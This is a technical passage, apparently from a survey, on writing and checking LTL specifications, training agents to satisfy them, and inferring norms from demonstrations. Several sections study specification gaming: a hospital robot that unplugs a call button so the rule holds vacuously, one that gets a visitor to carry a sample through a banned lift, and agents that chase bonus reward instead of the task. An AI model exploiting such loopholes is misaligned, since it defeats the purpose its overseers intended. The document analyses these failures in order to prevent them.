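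One common mistake is to leave out an "always". For "once the alarm has sounded, the door stays locked", a person might write G(*alarm* → *locked*), which lets the door open as soon as the alarm stops. The correct formula is G(*alarm* → G *locked*). Another mistake is to read the strong until as a weak until. Nine of the 11 students who thought aloud did this. Someone who reads it this way would think that ¬*in_B* U *disinfect* allows a robot never to disinfect.

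The phrase "exactly once" also causes trouble. Suppose a doctor wants a robot to give a drug exactly once, and an engineer writes

F(*dose* ∧ X G ¬*dose*).

This requires a dose with none after it, but allows any number before it. The trace {*dose*}, {*dose*}, {*dose*}, ∅, ∅, … satisfies the formula because the third dose is the last. The correct formula for infinite traces is ¬*dose* U (*dose* ∧ X G ¬*dose*), which also rules out any earlier dose. In the 2024 study, 14 people made this mistake in a question about a red light, and a third of the wrong answers came from the symposium.

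All three of these wrong formulas or readings allow too much. *Right or Wrong* (2024) found that about 15% of novices' attempts in LTL were too permissive, compared with about 7% in simpler logics without time. Such errors are easy to miss because the intended behaviour still satisfies the formula. For example, the drug formula passes if the engineer tests it on a run with a single dose.

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an online tutor based on this research. The tutor creates wrong answers by changing a correct formula in the ways people commonly misunderstand it, such as deleting a G. A learner who picks the wrong formula sees a trace that shows how it differs from the correct one. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong, most often because of a missing "always". The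 paper doesn't report whether they improved with practice. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser game in which the player can cast a spell only if a formula is true of the trace built so far.

### Satisfying a rule in the wrong way

A person can read a formula correctly and still miss a loophole. Suppose a robot has to answer patients who press a call button, and the rule is G(*request* → F *reply*). All four of these runs satisfy it:

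| Run | Why it satisfies the formula |
|---|---|
| {*request*}, ∅, {*reply*}, ∅ | The robot answers, as intended |
| ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅ | The robot has unplugged the button, so there are no requests |
| {*request*}, {*request*}, {*request*}, {*reply*} | One reply counts for all three requests |
| {*request*}, then 1,000 empty steps, then {*reply*} | The formula has no deadline |

The second run satisfies the formula vacuously because the condition *request* never occurs, so the rest of the rule never applies.

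An agent may have a reason to seek out this loophole. If 20 requests arrive during a shift and the robot has a 95% chance of answering each one, independently of the others, its chance of answering them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it unplugs the button first, it is certain to satisfy the formula. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula will therefore unplug the button if it can. Agents exploit errors in learned rewards in much the same way.

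Adding G ¬*unplug* would close this loophole, but the robot could still park in front of the button. G *button_works* would forbid every way of disabling the button, but would still let the robot block access to it. Requiring at least one request would be worse, because the robot would then fail on any day with no requests.

More simply, an agent can satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing, like the parked hospital robot or the self-driving car that never leaves its garage. Adding a goal that the agent must reach by a deadline prevents this.

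On finite traces, a requirement can become a ban. The 2024 study by Greenman and colleagues included the formula G(*red* → X(¬*red* ∧ X *red*)), which requires a red light, whenever it is on, to go off at the next step and come on again at the one after. Each time the light is on creates a new requirement, and a trace that ends cannot meet the last one. A finite trace therefore satisfies the formula only if the light is never on, which seven answers missed.

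### Ways to expose loopholes

Engineers can detect some loopholes with a vacuity check. Under the standard definition, given in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula can be replaced with anything without affecting whether the system satisfies it. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and co-authors developed an efficient version of the check by 2001, and commercial model checkers now routinely include such checks. A model checker is a program that tests whether every possible run of a modelled system satisfies a formula.

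For the call-button rule, the most demanding replacement for *reply* is "false", which gives G(*request* → F false), equivalent to G ¬*request*. If the system satisfies this formula too, requests never occur, so the part about replying makes no difference. If the system satisfies only the original rule, the model checker can produce a run in which a request occurs and the robot answers it. A person can then examine this run, which *LASA* (2025) calls an "interesting witness".

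A vacuous result can be harmless, as when a robot satisfies the ward rule because its deliveries never take it to ward A. The check also misses some loopholes. If even one possible run has a request before the robot reaches the plug, G ¬*request* is false and the call-button rule passes the check. G ¬*public_lift* also passes when a parked robot obeys it. Replacing *public_lift* with "true" gives G ¬true, which no run can satisfy, so *public_lift* affects the result and the formula isn't vacuous.

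Example traces, especially borderline ones, can reveal other mistakes. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples alongside a specification, or asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could find edge cases. This is easier in STL, where the program can measure how narrowly a run satisfies a formula and look for runs that barely comply.

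LTL has no such measure, but a program could use the common misconceptions instead. For example, deleting the G from the ward rule leaves *in_A* → (¬*in_B* W *disinfect*), which applies only if the robot starts in ward A. The trace ∅, {*in_A*}, {*in_B*} satisfies this version and violates the original. The program could show a nurse the question, "The robot starts in the hall, visits ward A and goes straight to ward B. Is that acceptable?" The nurse could answer without knowing any logic, and the answer would show which formula is wrong.

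*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that finds an LTLf formula by asking a teacher to label traces and answer questions in ordinary language. If each answer rules out half the remaining candidates, three answers are enough to choose among eight formulas. The paper leaves testing with human users, who will sometimes give wrong answers, to future work.

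*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, because explanations written by a language model may not be enough for non-experts. Timelines may help, but they need testing on people too, since Siu and colleagues' participants preferred the English versions but were no more accurate with them.

### The letter and the spirit of a norm

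Some loopholes don't show up in a trace. Suppose the hospital bans the robot from the public lift to keep samples away from the public, and the robot asks a visitor to carry the sample up in that lift. The robot never rides the lift, so *public_lift* stays false and the run satisfies G ¬*public_lift*, even though it defeats the purpose of the rule. If no proposition records who is carrying the sample, the trace can be identical to that of a robot that used the staff lift.

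Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the Spirit of a Norm*, argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that neither logic-based nor data-based approaches to machine ethics had addressed this. They are particularly critical of purely data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning, and propose combining learning from data with common-sense inference. Both had earlier helped make the case for explicit norms, but this argument implies that writing a norm down is not enough.

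The hospital could add a proposition for "a member of the public is carrying the sample", but only after somebody thought of that possibility. It could also record each rule's purpose next to its formula. A person or a language model could then judge whether an unusual run serves that purpose, but an LTL monitor could not.

### Inspecting a learned reward instead

Neither Siu and colleagues nor Hurley and colleagues compared formulas with learned rewards, so their results don't show which are easier to inspect. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI, or methods for making AI systems' decisions understandable. The review found that people performed very poorly even when they trusted the system more and felt they understood it better. People who use such explanations to inspect a learned reward may therefore do no better than people who read formulas.

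People can test a learned reward function on cases, even though it has no statement to read. For example, a nurse could check whether it gives a higher score to a run with one dose than to a run with three. This takes no knowledge of logic, and it tests the nurse's actual concern instead of an engineer's wording of it. People can test a formula the same way, by checking whether it permits or forbids each run.

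Testing cases one at a time can easily miss rare errors. If the reward is wrong about one case in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no errors. An engineer can improve the odds by training an agent to look for bad runs with high scores, but some may exist even if the agent finds none.

Formulas have a clearer advantage here, because a program can search all the runs they permit. To find out whether the drug rule allows two doses, an engineer can use a solver to look for a trace that satisfies both the rule and F(*dose* ∧ X F *dose*), which means "at least two doses". The solver would find such a trace for the faulty rule and prove that none exists for the correct one. But the engineer has to think of asking about a second dose and then write the question in LTL, which even researchers got wrong about 30% of the time.

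## Whether an agent can learn to satisfy a formula

Even after the hospital has checked its formulas and everyone agrees on what they permit, the robot still has to follow them. If the engineers knew every transition probability in the building, a planning program could compute the policy most likely to satisfy the formulas. But they rarely know, for example, how often a trolley blocks the corridor, so the robot has to find a good policy by trial and error.

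### Pairing the map with the monitor

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method that most researchers use:

1. Convert the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace.
2. Pair every state of the environment with every state of the automaton. The result is a larger MDP called the product.
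3. Attach rewards to the product's transitions so that behaviour the automaton accepts earns a high return.
4. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the product.

Suppose the hospital floor is a map of 100 cells, and the robot can move in four directions or disinfect. For the ward rule, the monitor can serve as the automaton. It has three states ("clear", "must disinfect" and "violated"), so the product has 100 × 3 = 300 states. From the state "outside ward B, must disinfect", the robot moves to "outside ward B, clear" if it disinfects, or to one of the 100 "violated" states if it enters the ward.

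A stationary policy on the product can enter the ward when the monitor is in "clear" and disinfect when it isn't. The product provides the memory that was missing in Arnold and colleagues' counterexample.

The robot could receive a reward of 1 if it reaches the lab without having broken the ward rule, and 0 otherwise, with the run ending at the lab. Without discounting, the expected return is then the probability of satisfying both the ward rule and F *at_lab*.

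Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can do the last step. It keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return from taking action a in product state x, which here means 300 × 5 = 1,500 numbers. When an action leads to state x′ and a reward r, the algorithm adjusts the estimate:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in x′, and α sets the size of the adjustment. High estimates spread backwards from the lab as the robot practises. The algorithm does not need the transition probabilities, because the robot acts in the real building or a simulator while a program updates the monitor.

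One real step can also train several estimates. When the robot walks into ward B, the program can work out which state the monitor would have moved to from each of its three states, and update all three estimates. LCER, a 2023 method by Voloshin and co-workers, reuses experience this way.

The product grows quickly with the number of rules. A two-state monitor for F *at_lab* would double it to 600 states, and ten more two-state monitors would bring it to 614,400. For products this large, researchers replace the table of estimates with a neural network.

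### Automata for runs that never end

A monitor that reports violations is enough for the ward rule, which is a safety property, but not for a liveness property such as G F *dock* on infinite traces. A Büchi automaton instead accepts a run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough for G F *dock*, and the automaton enters the accepting one whenever the robot docks.

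F G *upright*, the formula for swinging up a pendulum and holding it there, is harder. A deterministic Büchi automaton, whose next state depends only on its current state and the propositions, would have to identify the moment after which the pendulum never falls again, but that moment can't be identified from any finite part of the trace. A nondeterministic automaton can guess it by jumping from a "waiting" state to a "committed" one and rejecting the run if the pendulum falls later. The trace then no longer determines the automaton's state, so the product isn't an ordinary MDP.

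Limit-deterministic Büchi automata confine nondeterministic choices to an initial part. Once the automaton jumps to its accepting part, it never returns, and every later move is deterministic. In the product, each jump becomes an additional action for the agent. An agent learning to balance the pendulum therefore also learns when to jump. If it jumps too early and the pendulum falls, it can earn no more reward on that run.

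*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes how researchers came to use these automata. A 2014 method used Rabin automata, which are deterministic but have a more complicated acceptance test, which requires a run to visit some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. In 2019, another group found counterexamples in which the method's rewards did not match the formula, and proposed rewards based on limit-deterministic automata instead.

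### Finding rewards that match the formula

Even with the right automaton, discounting can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the robot can reach the lab in two ways. A ramp takes one step and works 90% of the time, but otherwise the robot gets stuck for good. The staff lift always comes eventually, with probability q at each step. F *at_lab* ranks the lift first, because it succeeds with probability 1. If the robot receives 1 on arrival and the discount factor is γ, the ramp is worth 0.9 and the lift is worth

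q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

| Chance q that the lift comes | Lift's value, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ needed to beat the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.9989 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.99989 |

Whatever the discount factor, the robot takes the ramp if the lift is slow enough. Alur and colleagues prove that more complex discounted rewards have the same problem, even if they depend on the whole history. For any such reward, there are transition probabilities under which a wrong policy maximises the reward.

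Several methods guarantee the right policy once the discount factor is high enough, but the last column shows that this threshold depends on q, which the learner doesn't know. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) objects that it is unclear how to choose such settings in practice and that these methods need a lot of experience. LCER uses a partial remedy called eventual discounting, which discounts only when the agent visits an accepting state. Waiting then doesn't reduce the lift's value, so it stays higher than the ramp's for every q. For formulas in general, the match is still approximate and depends on the discount factor.

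Averaging the reward per step also removes the penalty for waiting. A reward machine that gives 1 for every step after the robot first reaches the lab has a long-run average equal to the probability of reaching it. G F *dock* is more difficult. Suppose each step at the dock earns 1. A risky robot ends up permanently docked with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down, for an average of 0.9. A reliable robot docks once every 100 steps without fail, for an average of 0.01. The risky robot has the higher average, even though it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the reliable robot satisfies it with probability 1. Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that reads only the propositions fails on G F *dock* in some environment, but leave open whether one that also reads the environment's states and actions could succeed.

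*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) answered this question for LTL and for the somewhat larger class of objectives that automata can describe. It first shows that average rewards without memory are not enough. In its example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. From home it can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it can only drive home. The beginning of a run doesn't affect the long-run average, so a car that makes one trip and then stays at home for ever scores the same as one that never leaves. Whatever rewards the designer chooses, if making one trip is optimal, then never leaving is also optimal. Knowing the transition probabilities wouldn't help, because nothing in this example is random.

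Memory solves the problem, because a reward machine can count visits as "none", "one" or "more than one" and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is "one". The paper's general construction rewards the agent for committing to a loop that satisfies the formula. It selects suitable loops in the product, with one action for each state, and gives 1 for every step on which the agent follows its loop. The reward does not depend on how often the loop passes the dock, so the reliable robot can average 1 while the risky one averages 0.9.

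To select these loops, the designer must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Without that knowledge, the reward machine must record every transition the agent has seen and revise the loops when the agent sees a new one. For the 300-state hospital product, 150,000 transitions are conceivable, so the machine could need 2^150,000 different records. The result shows what average rewards can do in principle, but the machine would be too large to write out for a real building.

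### What finite experience can guarantee

Even with matching rewards, a hospital doesn't know how long to train its robot. Ideally, an algorithm would guarantee that after N steps of experience, the learned policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. N can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. Objectives that allow such a guarantee are called PAC-learnable, for "probably approximately correct".

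*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when checking a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a trace satisfies it. This includes "the box is cold for the first two steps" but excludes F *goal* and G ¬*kitchen*, which are among the simplest formulas in the logic.

For example, a robot may have to get through a locked door with two buttons beside it. One button has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door on each press, and the other never opens it. After 10,000 presses of each, the probability that the robot has seen nothing happen is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99%, in which case it has no evidence about which button works. Yet always pressing the working button satisfies F *goal* with probability 1, because the robot can keep pressing for ever, while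 always pressing the other satisfies it with probability 0.

The robot could get round this particular puzzle by alternating between the buttons for ever. Yang and colleagues rule that out by making the wrong action dangerous. With the same tiny probability p, it leads to a trap that the agent can't leave. The robot now sees nothing in 10,000 presses of each button with probability 98%. A policy's chance of success if the left button is the right one, plus its chance if the right-hand button is, now always equals 1. No policy can therefore be near-optimal in both cases, and a learner that has seen nothing fails at least half the time in one of them. The learner sees nothing in N tries with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so half of that must be no more than δ, which gives

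N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

No single N is enough for every p. For 90% confidence, N must be at least 1.6 million if p is one in a million, and at least 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion.

The proof extends to every formula without a fixed horizon. For each such formula, the agent can repeat some sequence of behaviour any number of times, and later events could still change whether the formula is satisfied. Under the ward rule, for example, the robot could wait in the hall for any length of time and still violate the rule afterwards by going straight from ward A to ward B.

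Yang and colleagues also ran published algorithms on a small environment of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more steps an algorithm needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time. Someone training a robot in an unfamiliar building wouldn't know how small p was.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety formulas are not PAC-learnable. A robot that has stood beside the open staircase for a million steps can't rule out a one-in-a-billion chance of falling at each step, and even that chance would reduce the value of G ¬*fallen* from 1 to 0.

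### Deadlines, discounts and the long run

These impossibility results might not matter much to a hospital. At one press per second, the working button takes eleven and a half days on average to open the door, and nobody would wait that long for a sample. If the robot must get through within 1,000 steps, even the best policy succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Pressing the wrong button then lowers the probability of success by at most 0.001, which is within any reasonable ε. The deadline makes the formula learnable because such rare events now have little effect on the probability of success.

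Deadlines make formulas long in plain LTL. For example, "the box stays cold for 100 steps" needs 100 terms joined by "and". Researchers have designed languages that can express such requirements briefly, and the same guarantees apply to these languages.

Discounting works for a similar reason. With a discount factor of 0.9, the working button is worth about 0.00001, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Yang and colleagues (2023) show more generally that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for any tolerance ε, there is a horizon H such that two runs with the same first H steps always score within ε of each other. With the same discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1, H = 66 is enough for a tolerance of 0.01. F *goal* has no such horizon, because for any H, two runs can match for H steps and then one can reach the goal while the other never does.

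If a program can also compute the objective to any accuracy, a program can find H and carry out the learning. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that three existing objectives are PAC-learnable: discounted reward machines, a discounted reward for limit-deterministic automata, and Littman and colleagues' geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random time. Eventual discounting doesn't meet the condition, because a run can go without reward for any number of steps and still earn the full reward later.

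The 2023 definition puts no limit on how fast N may grow. The proof treats every possible history up to step H as a separate state. On the hospital map, with 100 cells, five actions and H = 66, that gives about 10^178 states. So the theorem shows that a finite amount of experience is enough, but the robot would need a better algorithm to learn in a reasonable time.

An agent can learn to satisfy the original formula if its engineers know more about the environment. If they can guarantee that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, a robot that tries an action 1,000 times has at most about a 0.00004 probability of never seeing a given possible result. A 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and co-workers gives a guarantee that depends on the engineers being right about the 1% minimum. Another algorithm, from 2019, returns a policy and a bound on how far it might be from the best,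 but the bound can be 1, which is uninformative.

The weakest guarantee is that the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm with this guarantee. In round k, it solves a discounted problem with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal for the average reward, and therefore for the formula. But nobody can tell when the algorithm has reached that round, so the hospital would never know whether the robot was ready.

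### When the reward almost never comes

In practice, training often fails for a simpler reason. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that explores at random may never receive it. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in agents that also pursue an ordinary reward. In their FlatWorld environment, the agent is a point moving around a plane. The formula requires it to keep visiting the red, green and yellow regions and never enter the blue one. It also earns small bonuses in purple regions. The agent can collect bonuses from the start, but the formula earns it nothing until it has visited all three required regions, so it learns to ignore the formula.

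Their method, CyclER, gives credit for partial progress. It lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state, and then the paths that lead from there to an accepting state again. After each run, it checks how far the agent got along each path. Suppose the agent visits red and then green before the run ends:

| Path through the automaton | Steps completed | Credit |
|---|---|---|
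| All three regions at once | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Red, then yellow and green at once | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |

CyclER uses the path with the most credit, which here is the last one. The first two paths are impossible if the regions don't overlap, but the designer doesn't have to know that. Each step earns credit only once until the agent reaches an accepting state, so the agent can't gain by repeating a step, as the vacuum robot did by dumping out its dirt.

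Shah and colleagues compared CyclER with LCER, which gives no credit for partial progress. The table shows the average number of visits to an accepting state per run, with the ordinary reward in brackets. In Zones, a simulated robot has to keep visiting four coloured areas. In Buttons, it has to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles.

| Method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
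| CyclER | 2.0 (45.3) | 1.8 (−27.8) | 2.6 (30.4) |
| LCER | 0.0 (103.4) | 0.0 (−3.8) | 0.0 (118.8) |
| LCER, trained without the ordinary reward | 0.8 (30.8) | 0.0 (−2.7) | 0.6 (13.2) |

LCER earned more ordinary reward in all three environments by never completing the task. Removing this distraction helped only a little, so the lack of early feedback was also a problem. In Zones and Buttons, CyclER also rewarded the robot for getting closer to its next target. Two older methods that measure distance but score each run as a whole made no visits in either environment. The CyclER agents made about two visits per run, which shows that they had learned to repeat the task, though a finite test can't show that they would repeat it forever.

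The designer still has to weight the formula against the ordinary reward. In FlatWorld, with a weight of 200, the CyclER agent made no visits and earned 69.6 in bonuses. With a weight of 300, it made 2.0 visits and earned 37.2, and raising the weight to 400 changed little. Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough weight gives the formula priority over the ordinary reward, provided that the best policies beat all others by some minimum margin. Designers rarely know that margin, so they have to search for a weight, as Neufeld and colleagues did for their penalties in Pac-Man.

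### Giving the agent the formula to read

The methods described so far train one policy for one formula, so a new instruction requires more training. LTL2Action, a 2021 system by Vaezipoor and co-workers, instead gives the policy the formula as an input. After each step, the system rewrites the formula by progression, the operation that produced the ward rule's monitor, so the policy receives the part it still has to satisfy. An agent trained on many formulas can then follow new formulas that use the same propositions.

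In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to TextWorld, where an agent reads descriptions of a kitchen and chooses written commands. It has to find a cookbook, follow the recipe and eat the meal. They first tested GATA, the leading agent of its kind at the time. GATA opened the cookbook in at most 15% of test games, so it usually played without reading the recipe. Its scores hardly changed when they retrained it with the instructions deleted. GATA was collecting points for individual steps without following the recipe. On slightly harder recipes, the percentage of games it completed was only about half the percentage of available points it earned.

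The new agent receives up to three formulas. F *at_kitchen* requires it to find the kitchen, and X *cookbook_examined* requires it to open the cookbook at the next step. The recipe then becomes a list such as F *have_apple* ∧ F *have_meal* ∧ F *meal_eaten*, and items disappear from the list as the agent completes them. The agent receives a reward of 1 for satisfying a formula and −1 for violating one, and a violation ends the game. The agent outperformed GATA in experiments with more than 500 games.

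The test provides little evidence about temporal constraints, because the recipe formulas don't specify an order. The game itself prevents the agent from eating a meal it hasn't cooked. Tuli and colleagues also introduced a list of remaining tasks, additional rewards and a new way for games to end, all at the same time. They used a small hand-built program to extract the formulas from the game's text, and GATA's own record of the game to decide which propositions were true. GATA dates from 2020, so its failure to open the cookbook is poor evidence about current language models.

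### Learning without an automaton

Sometimes building the automaton is the main obstacle. In the worst case, the computation needed for the conversion grows doubly exponentially. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) avoids the conversion by training two neural networks. The predictor takes the run so far as input and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. The actor chooses actions using the current state and the predictor's internal features. A program labels completed runs as successes or failures, and the predictor learns from those labels.

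The idea is that different automaton states usually imply different chances of success, so a good predictor has to keep track of something equivalent to the automaton state. Brozovich and colleagues prove that this works if, at every environment state, the chances for any two automaton states differ by more than four times the predictor's error. This is a strong assumption. A hospital robot that disinfects on every trip, whether or not it needs to, could succeed equally often from "clear" and "must disinfect", so nothing in its runs would train a predictor to distinguish the two. The assumption is also hard to meet early in training, when almost every run fails and all the chances are close to zero.

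In the first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a yellow one after any visit to an orange one, avoid a red one and not collide with another robot. Actor-Predictor averaged a reward of 0.091, against 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, both of which had the automaton. It learned more slowly than either because it received no credit for partial progress. Its lead over CyclER is uncertain because CyclER's results varied by about 0.02 across five training runs.

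The second experiment used a rule that LTL can't express. The agent had to do one errand any number of times and then a second errand exactly as many times. No finite automaton can count without limit, so for CyclER the researchers capped the count at 15, which required an automaton with 137 states. CyclER reached a count of 2. Actor-Predictor reached 9 in four of its five training runs and got stuck at 1 in the other. GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts, also stayed at 1.

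The predictor may not be the only cause of this result. Actor-Predictor trains its actor with a version of GRPO that gives far more weight to the highest rewards. Without that extra weight, Actor-Predictor stayed at 1, as plain GRPO did. The comparison doesn't show how well GRPO would have done with the same weighting and no predictor.

Giving up the automaton also makes the agent's memory harder to inspect. The hospital monitor's state shows whether the robot still has to disinfect, whereas the predictor's features are just numbers. Brozovich and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover the automaton's state from these features, and it was right 99.6% of the time in the first experiment. But they needed the automaton to label the training data, so this check isn't available for specifications whose automaton is too large to build.

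## Whether constraints can be learned from experts

Someone has to supply a formula before an agent can learn to satisfy it. An expert who can't state a rule may still be able to show the robot how to make a delivery, or say which of two runs was better. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) turns such demonstrations into a reward function. Several research groups have tried to infer a formula instead, hoping to get a readable rule that nobody has to write.

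### Three demonstrations that fit too many rules

Suppose a nurse demonstrates three deliveries:

- {*in_A*}, {*disinfect*}, {*at_lab*}
- {*in_A*}, ∅, {*at_lab*}
- ∅, {*disinfect*}, {*at_lab*}

The nurse never enters ward B, so the three runs satisfy all of these formulas:

| Formula | Meaning | Entering ward B without disinfecting | Disinfecting, then entering ward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | Anything is acceptable | allowed | allowed |
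| ¬*in_B* W *disinfect* | Enter ward B only after disinfecting | forbidden | allowed |
| G ¬*in_B* | Never enter ward B | forbidden | forbidden |

A fourth delivery, in which the nurse disinfects and then enters ward B, would rule out G ¬*in_B*. But no demonstration can rule out "true", because every trace satisfies it, and good demonstrations can't rule out any other formula that is weaker than the right one. A program given only good demonstrations therefore needs another criterion for choosing a formula. If it always picks the shortest, it returns "true", and if it always picks the strictest, it returns a formula that allows only the three recorded runs.

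*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) combines the two preferences. The user sets a maximum size, and the program searches for the strictest formula within it. It starts with "true" and repeatedly uses a solver to find a formula that fits every example and forbids more than the previous one, until no stricter formula of the permitted size exists. Several formulas may meet this standard, and the program returns one of them. This may not be the expert's rule, since Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough to identify such formulas exactly.

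Given the nurse's deliveries, this method would select G ¬*in_B* over ¬*in_B* W *disinfect* because the first formula forbids more. The method can therefore ban anything the nurse had no reason to do.

The method can also learn formulas that are too lenient. Roy and colleagues tested two versions on 12 common LTL patterns, with 10,000 example traces for each. The better version found a formula at least as strict as the original in five cases, and the other version in three. The better version used a shortcut that gives up the guarantee of finding the strictest formula.

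### Comparing the expert with random behaviour

Another way to rule out "true" is to ask what an agent with no rules would have done. Suppose a robot that moves at random enters ward B on 40% of deliveries. It would avoid the ward on three deliveries in a row with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, so the nurse's three runs are weak evidence of a rule. It would avoid the ward on twenty in a row only about 0.004% of the time, so twenty such runs would show that the nurse avoids ward B. They would not show why, since perhaps no patient there needed anything.

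Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, build this comparison into their search. They measure how badly a run breaks a formula by its violation cost, the discounted count of steps that the monitor would have to ignore. A formula φ then has two scores, both of which should be low:

- fit: violation cost of φ for the demonstrator − violation cost of φ for random behaviour
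- length: the number of symbols in φ

The formula "True" has a fit of 0 because nobody can violate it. The search keeps a population of 100 formulas, all beginning with G, and mutates and recombines them for 50 generations. It returns the formulas that no other formula in the population beats on both scores.

Kasenberg and Scheutz calculate the demonstrator's violation cost in two ways, from the states that occurred or from the actions the demonstrator chose. In their first test, the agent can either try to reach a good state, which works 1% of the time, or not try. The demonstrator wants G *good* and tries at every step, but reaches the good state only once in three runs. Scoring the states led 18 of 20 searches to return G false, a rule that nothing can satisfy, while scoring the actions led all 20 to G *good*. An expert who tries hard and fails can therefore still teach the rule, provided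 that the program has the transition probabilities and can determine that the attempts were worthwhile.

In the second test, a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery followed G((X *vacuum*) U *clean*), which means roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". None of the searches returned this formula. They all returned two shorter ones, G *clean* and G F *clean*, and G F *clean* also had a better fit. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the shorter formulas describe the behaviour better because they lead to the same runs. They do in this room, but a robot that waits for a person to clean up can satisfy G F *clean* and violate the original. The demonstrations don't show which formula should apply in a building where a person also cleans.

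Each search took about nine hours on this problem when it scored actions, although the environment has only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning could easily have recovered a suitable reward in both tests, probably faster.

### Demonstrators with norms and demonstrators with rewards

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares norm inference with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), testing each method on the kind of demonstrator that should suit it least.

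The demonstrator for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was a care robot that followed a norm about consent. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of asking for care and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent. The robot must provide care exactly when the patient's latest signal was a request. After 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, the IRL agent was wrong on 30% to 70% of steps in each of 500 trials.

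Kasenberg and colleagues blame the Markov assumption, because the current state doesn't include the patient's current wishes. But the state does include whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so the robot can comply with those wishes by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. This policy is stationary, and a Markov reward of 1 for each action that follows it makes it optimal.

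Their IRL program couldn't express that reward, because it gave each state a fixed value whatever the robot did there. In this environment, the next state depends only on the robot's action and chance. With fixed values for states, the same action is therefore best everywhere, so the robot learns either to give care all the time or never to give it. We would expect such a robot to be wrong about half the time. The experiment shows a limit of rewards that depend only on states, and a reward that also depends on actions would have been enough. Such a reward wouldn't be enough in Arnold and colleagues' three-state counterexample, because its middle state doesn't record the previous choice.

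Kasenberg and colleagues didn't run norm inference on the consent task. They say that it could find the norm in principle, but that the search would take a long time because the formula is so complex.

For norm inference, the demonstrator was an agent that maximised reward in a 4 × 4 grid of squares with random values. The program inferred formulas from the agent's behaviour, and a second agent followed them. In many of the 50 trials, the second agent earned nearly as much as the first. A plausible reason is that the best plan in such a grid is often to go to a valuable square and stay there, which a short formula can describe.

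Kasenberg and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. That is a strength for prediction but a weakness for finding out what an expert requires, because the program returned norms for this demonstrator even though it had none.

### Asking which run is better

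Comparisons provide evidence that good demonstrations lack, because comparisons include runs the expert likes less. If a nurse prefers a run with disinfection to the same run without it, the formula "true" can't explain the preference, since both runs satisfy it.

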